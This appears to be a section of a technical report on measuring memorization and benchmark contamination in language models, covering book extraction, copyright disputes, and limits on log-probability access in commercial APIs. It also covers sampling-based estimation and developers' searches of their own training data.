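The matching passages are strong evidence of memorization, even though the developers had not disclosed their training data. The researchers supplied no text from the book after the opening, and some of the passages ran to thousands of words. They claim memorization only for the text they recovered, which included nearly all of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of them in copyright.

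The low results are much harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% may reflect its safeguards more than its memorization. Most of the team's experiments with copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The model might never have memorized a missing passage, a filter might have blocked it, or the model's output might have diverged from the book earlier. Extraction probabilities could help distinguish some of these explanations, because they are calculated for each passage using the book's actual preceding text, even if the model would have written something else there.

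The percentages can't be used to rank the four models by memorization, because the team used different settings for each model and reported the best run. They also don't measure how likely an ordinary user is to receive a passage. Commercial models change or disappear, which can make the measurements hard to repeat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, was no longer available in Claude's own interface by the end of November 2025. Anyone with a copy of Llama 3.1's weights can still repeat the earlier measurements.

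### Use in copyright disputes

Copyright cases about language models raise three questions: whether training on protected works is lawful, whether the model is a copy of those works, and whether its outputs are copies. Measurements of memorization are mainly relevant to the last two. In the United States, much depends on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

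Authors can cite Llama 3.1 70B as evidence against the argument that models contain only general statistical patterns. Cooper and colleagues (2025), a team that included legal scholars, argue that a model might legally be a copy or derivative work of a book even if it contains only a substantial part of the book's protected expression. On this view, every download of an open-weight model could count as distributing the books it has memorized. Statutory damages in the United States can reach $150,000 per work.

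Developers can reply that most models memorized little or nothing of most books, and that a model that mostly produces new text may still qualify for fair use. If a passage takes thousands of prompts to extract, the person who wrote the prompts may be partly responsible. The amount memorized also varies widely between books, which makes it difficult for authors to sue as a group, because you can tell almost nothing about whether a model memorized *Sandman Slim* from whether it memorized Harry Potter.

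Memorized text is not always extractable in practice. A probability of 10^−21 may be good evidence that a model encodes a passage, even though the chance that any user will ever see it is effectively zero. Cooper and colleagues think a copy inside a model could matter legally even if nobody can retrieve it, but they also note that the law may require a more practical standard than the one used to show memorization scientifically.

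Courts had reached different conclusions by January 2026. Ahmed and colleagues describe two American decisions that training can be fair use, with limits. Both judges noted that the authors who sued had not presented convincing evidence that the models could reproduce their works. A German court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by the music rights society GEMA. It found that both storing memorized text in a model and reproducing it in outputs can infringe copyright. That ruling was then under appeal.

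## Access to the probabilities of commercial models

Anyone can rerun the book measurements on Llama 3.1, but most leading commercial models run only on their developers' servers, and the developers decide which log-probabilities, if any, users receive. OpenAI and Google have both offered log-probabilities and later restricted them.

### What the interfaces returned in late 2026

OpenAI's rule on log-probabilities depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. Its recent models can write hidden reasoning first, and the reasoning effort setting controls how much. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* (version of 25 November 2026), developers must remove requests for log-probabilities unless the effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so they return no log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that they can return log-probabilities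 for their own answers when they don't reason.

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms the restriction for GPT-6 Astra in its entry of 3 September. The entry of 17 November on the newer GPT-6.2 models doesn't mention log-probabilities.

In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from about March 2026, a developer quoted the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". But in tests reported in the same thread, GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 did return log-probabilities for the tokens they wrote, though requests for several alternatives per token often failed. Some of OpenAI's reasoning models therefore return log-probabilities when reasoning is off, contrary to the common claim that OpenAI refuses them for all such models. The older GPT-4o also returned them, according to users in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, but OpenAI will shut it down on 14 January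 2027.

Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* on 16 July 2025 that Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers, would return log-probabilities for each chosen token and its top alternatives. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* report that Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro stopped returning log-probabilities overnight, and that Google's server began rejecting requests for them as unsupported.

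In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's forum, J_Kvt asked whether the missing support was a bug. J_Kvt could still get log-probabilities from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Someone replied that the change was intended and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. The reply is undated and the writer's role is unclear, so it doesn't count as an official statement, but the server's error message supports it. Neither the reply nor the error message establishes whether Gemini 4 returns log-probabilities.

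When Ahmed and colleagues extracted books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 3 in August and September 2025, neither company's interface gave them usable log-probabilities. Both companies may have changed their interfaces since then.

An auditor who downloads an open-weight model avoids these limits. A company that hosts the same model may return less probability data, so an auditor has to check each host's interface.

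### Why log-probabilities for the model's own tokens are not enough

OpenAI recommends log-probabilities for measuring a model's confidence in its own answers, for instance when it classifies texts. A contamination test instead uses the log-probabilities of a text that someone else wrote.

Suppose an auditor gives a model the first 10 tokens of a 60-token question and asks for the rest. The model reproduces the next six tokens and then departs from the original. The auditor has log-probabilities for those six tokens and almost nothing for the other 44. The six are also a biased sample, because a model seldom generates a token it assigns a low probability.

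Asking the model to repeat the question doesn't help either, since models copy new text as readily as training text.

If an interface lists the most probable alternatives for each token, researchers can work through a text one token at a time. Doing this for 1,000 questions of 100 tokens each takes 100,000 requests and about five million input tokens, which costs less than a dollar at the September 2026 price of GPT-6 Luna.

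The results would still be hard to use. A chat model receives the cut-off text as a message in a conversation and may answer it instead of continuing it, which changes the probabilities. The exact probability of a token outside the list is also unknown. If the last of 20 listed tokens has a probability of 0.002, the log-probability of an unlisted token could be anything below −6.2.

### The interface that scored supplied text

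OpenAI's Completions interface once let users obtain what an auditor needs, a log-probability for each token of a text they submitted. The interface continued plain text without putting it into a chat format, and its "echo" option, according to OpenAI's documentation, returned the prompt together with the completion. To get log-probabilities for the submitted text alone, a user could request log-probabilities, turn on "echo" and set the number of new tokens to zero.

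*Possible bug?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, shows the method with text-davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3. The poster complained that the same short question returned different log-probabilities on every request. An auditor looking for small effects would therefore have had to average the results of several requests. Shi and colleagues needed this kind of score to search for copyrighted books in GPT-3.

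OpenAI removed the access in stages:

- In 2023, OpenAI labelled the Completions interface "legacy" and announced that it had no plans to release new models there.
- In October 2023, it stopped returning log-probabilities for the prompt with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Only two base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, still offered them.
- On 15 December 2023, OpenAI added log-probabilities to its chat interface, but only for the tokens that a model generates.
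- On 4 January 2024, it retired text-davinci-003 and the other older completion models.
- On 28 September 2026, according to the schedule in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it shut down the two base models and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. OpenAI's November list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes them, which fits that schedule.

Developers noticed early that they had lost access to log-probabilities. One wrote in *Logprobs are missing from the Chat endpoints* that their team relied on them for prompts and would move to open-source models sooner without them.

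### Which tests still work on a closed model

The last column of the table reflects the OpenAI and Google interfaces described above.

| Tests | What the auditor needs | Possible on a closed model in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, zlib ratio, Min-K% Prob, DC-PDD | The log-probability of each token in a supplied text | No |
| Min-K%++, Gap-K% | The full distribution at every position | No |
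| Order test, canaries, CoDeC, ReCaLL, neighbour comparison | The total log-probability of several supplied texts | No |
| LLM Dataset Inference and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Several membership scores for each text | No |
| LiRA | A score for the text, and many comparable reference models | No |
| Extraction probability, conformal test | Log-probabilities of a supplied continuation, often with the 40 most likely tokens | Only by sampling, for passages that the model writes fairly often |
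| CDD | Repeated answers at a chosen temperature | On models that let the user set the temperature |
| Token-only dataset inference | Permission to fine-tune the model | Rarely |
| Guided completion, multiple-choice quiz, comparison with reworded questions | The model's written answers | Yes |

Some tests that don't need log-probabilities are also becoming harder to run. CDD compares a greedy answer with samples drawn at a temperature of 0.8, but GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature. OpenAI is also phasing out fine-tuning, which some other tests require. Since 7 May 2026, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model there have been unable to start, and existing customers will lose the option on 6 January 2027.

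The tests that remain available are among the least sensitive. On the GSM8K problems in OLMo-Detect, guided completion and the quiz identified few of the training-set problems that the zlib ratio detected.

### Estimating probabilities from samples

An auditor with text-only access can in principle estimate a token's probability by counting. The auditor submits the text up to that token, asks for one more token n times, and counts how often the right one appears. If its true probability is p, the standard error of the estimated log-probability is approximately

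√((1 − p) / (n × p))

Estimating a token's log-probability by repeated sampling takes far more samples when the token is unlikely. For a token with a probability of 0.5, 100 samples give a standard error of about 0.1 in the natural log-probability. For a token with a probability of 0.001, the same precision takes about 100,000 samples.

Suppose a 100-token question has 95 tokens with a probability of 0.5 and five with a probability of 0.001. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, a single exposure raised the average log-probability by 0.022 per token, so an auditor might want a standard error of 0.01. If the auditor samples every position equally, this takes about 5,100 samples per token, or about 510,000 requests for one question. At the September 2026 price of GPT-6 Sol, without discounts for repeated input, the requests would cost about $56 for one question and $56,000 for a benchmark of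 1,000 questions. A scoring pass would process the question's 100 tokens once, for a fraction of a cent.

An auditor who averages over many questions can take fewer samples per token, but only up to a point. With 100 samples, a token with a probability of 0.001 has about a 90% chance of not appearing at all. The auditor then knows only that the token is rare, and any number they substitute for the missing value will affect the result.

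The calculation also assumes that the model continues the text directly and that the interface doesn't drop the least likely tokens before sampling. A user in the GPT-5.2 thread believed that OpenAI had fixed a cut-off for some models so that only the most likely tokens, which together make up 98% of the probability, could appear. If so, no number of samples would reveal the probability of a token below the cut-off.

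Sampling works much better for passages with a high extraction probability. If a model produces a distinctive 50-token passage in 5 of 100 attempts, the auditor has strong evidence of memorization and a rough estimate of the passage's extraction probability. Most training texts have a far lower extraction probability.

### Why companies withhold probabilities

Neither OpenAI's pages nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason for the restrictions. One likely reason is that log-probabilities help competitors copy a model. A competitor can train a new model to imitate the original's answers, and probabilities make each answer more informative. If the original gives a token a probability of 0.6, a competitor can read that figure directly from a returned log-probability, but with text-only access needs about 100 samples to estimate it with a standard error of 0.05.

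Full probability distributions can also reveal part of a model's design. The last layer of a typical language model uses a fixed linear calculation to turn a vector of a few thousand numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores can therefore vary in only a few thousand independent ways, and someone who collects the distributions for enough prompts can work out the vector's length.

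Companies may also withhold log-probabilities to keep a model's reasoning hidden. The probability of an answer depends on the reasoning that the model wrote before it, so log-probabilities could leak clues about that reasoning. They are also a poor guide to confidence in such models. Once the reasoning has reached an answer, the model may give it a probability near 1 even if the reasoning was wrong.

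Scoring a supplied text also takes more computation than continuing a prompt, because it requires scores for the vocabulary after every token instead of only after the last. Services that reuse stored calculations for repeated prompts would have to redo some of those calculations.

Companies facing copyright claims may also see little benefit in giving authors a tool for measuring memorization, though there is no direct evidence that this influenced OpenAI or Google.

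The risk of copying is a weaker argument against scoring supplied text than against returning full distributions. A competitor who could score only one chosen token per request would need about 100,000 requests to reconstruct a single distribution over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A usage limit could prevent this. Google has used such limits before, and one user in *Get logprobs at output token level* reached the daily quota for log-probabilities after three requests.

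### What a company could give auditors

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* makes the general case for giving auditors more access than the public, with technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks. For contamination tests, the extra access could be quite narrow. Consider a benchmark of 1,000 questions with 100 tokens each and a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens:

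| What the company returns | Numbers returned for one pass | Tests it allows |
|---|---|---|
| One total log-probability per question | 1,000 | Average loss, zlib ratio, and with further passes CoDeC, ReCaLL and the order test |
| One log-probability per token | 100,000 | The above, plus Min-K% Prob and DC-PDD |
| The full distribution at every position | 10 billion | The above, plus Min-K%++ and Gap-K% |

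The first option reveals very little about the model but still allows the order test, which needs no matched controls. It would suit an auditor checking a whole benchmark. The second would be more useful to an author with one disputed book, because it shows which passages have unusually high probability under the model.

Even with better access to scores, researchers still need comparison texts that the model wasn't trained on. A developer could help with this too, by searching its training data to confirm that the texts are absent. An outsider can only infer their absence from publication dates or from the fact that a text was never published.

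The auditor would also need to know that the scores come from the model the public uses. One user in the GPT-5 thread alleged, without giving evidence, that OpenAI had calculated the log-probabilities it returned separately from those it used for sampling. An auditor could test for a difference between the two by sampling repeatedly through the public interface and comparing how often common tokens appear with their reported probabilities.

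A model may also be retired before a dispute about it is settled. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but may give only about two weeks for preview versions. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated access to a model after the shutdown date, which would let an auditor repeat a test. A company could also agree to keep a copy for that purpose.

### How benchmark authors use the tests

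Researchers who publish a new benchmark often want to show that models have not seen it. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) built CausalProbe 2024, a benchmark of cause-and-effect questions, from text published after 1 January 2024. They tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose training data ended in August 2023 at the latest. As a second check, they ran Min-K% Prob on their benchmark and three older ones, and concluded that theirs was fresher.

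The dates are better evidence than the scores because, if the stated cut-offs are correct, the models cannot have trained on exact copies of articles written later. The Min-K% comparison is between recent news and older collections that differ in subject and style, including one that ChatGPT wrote. As with WikiMIA, those differences could affect the scores even if no model had trained on any of the texts. A score from an open model also cannot show that a text was absent from a closed model's training data.

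All four models did much worse on CausalProbe 2024 than on the older benchmarks. Chi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models rely on causal knowledge from their training data instead of reasoning. They argue that unfamiliar content is the main explanation because the news text is close to everyday life and contains few specialist terms. But questions in plain language can still be hard, and one version of the benchmark deliberately includes misleading causal claims, so evidence that the benchmark is unseen does not by itself explain the lower scores.

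Senatorov and colleagues also used CoDeC to argue that older benchmarks are contaminated, before training models to write their reasoning as executable graphs. They scored five existing datasets and their altered version of GSM8K on five models. None of the 30 scores reached 80%, the level that Zawalski and colleagues treat as a warning sign. The table shows three models of roughly similar size.

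| Model | GSM8K | MATH | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.1% | 70.8% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34.9% | 51.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.2% | 26.3% | 0.0% |

Falcon 3 stands out on all three datasets, which is a good reason to investigate it first. This result doesn't show whether Falcon 3 was trained on test questions or only on official training splits.

The low scores are weaker evidence. ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, has been public since 2021, so the developers of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 could have included it in their training data. As with the altered GSM8K, help with a strict format could keep the CoDeC score near zero even after exposure. A benchmark author who cites a low score as proof that a model hasn't seen the data would need to show that the score rises when a similar model is trained on the benchmark.

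### How developers search their own data

Developers can search their training data directly for a benchmark's questions. A common method is to search for runs of tokens that a question shares with a training document, such as the 13-grams used to build MIMIR and OLMo-Detect. An exact match of a long, distinctive question proves that its wording was in the data, which no test based on log-probabilities can do.

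If the search finds nothing, the data may still contain close variants. Changing every 13th token of a question leaves 92% of its tokens in place, but the new version shares no 13-gram with the original. Translations and paraphrases, like the semantic duplicates in OLMo 3's training data, are even harder to find. Searching for shorter runs of tokens would catch more variants but would also match common phrases more often.

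A search also covers only the data that the developer includes. Benchmark questions can enter during pre-training, mid-training or post-training, so a search of the pre-training data alone misses any that entered in the later two stages. Unless the data are public, outsiders have to trust that the search was complete.

If a developer publishes the list of matching questions, other researchers can also compare the model's accuracy on those questions with its accuracy on the rest, using a model known not to have trained on the benchmark as a control.
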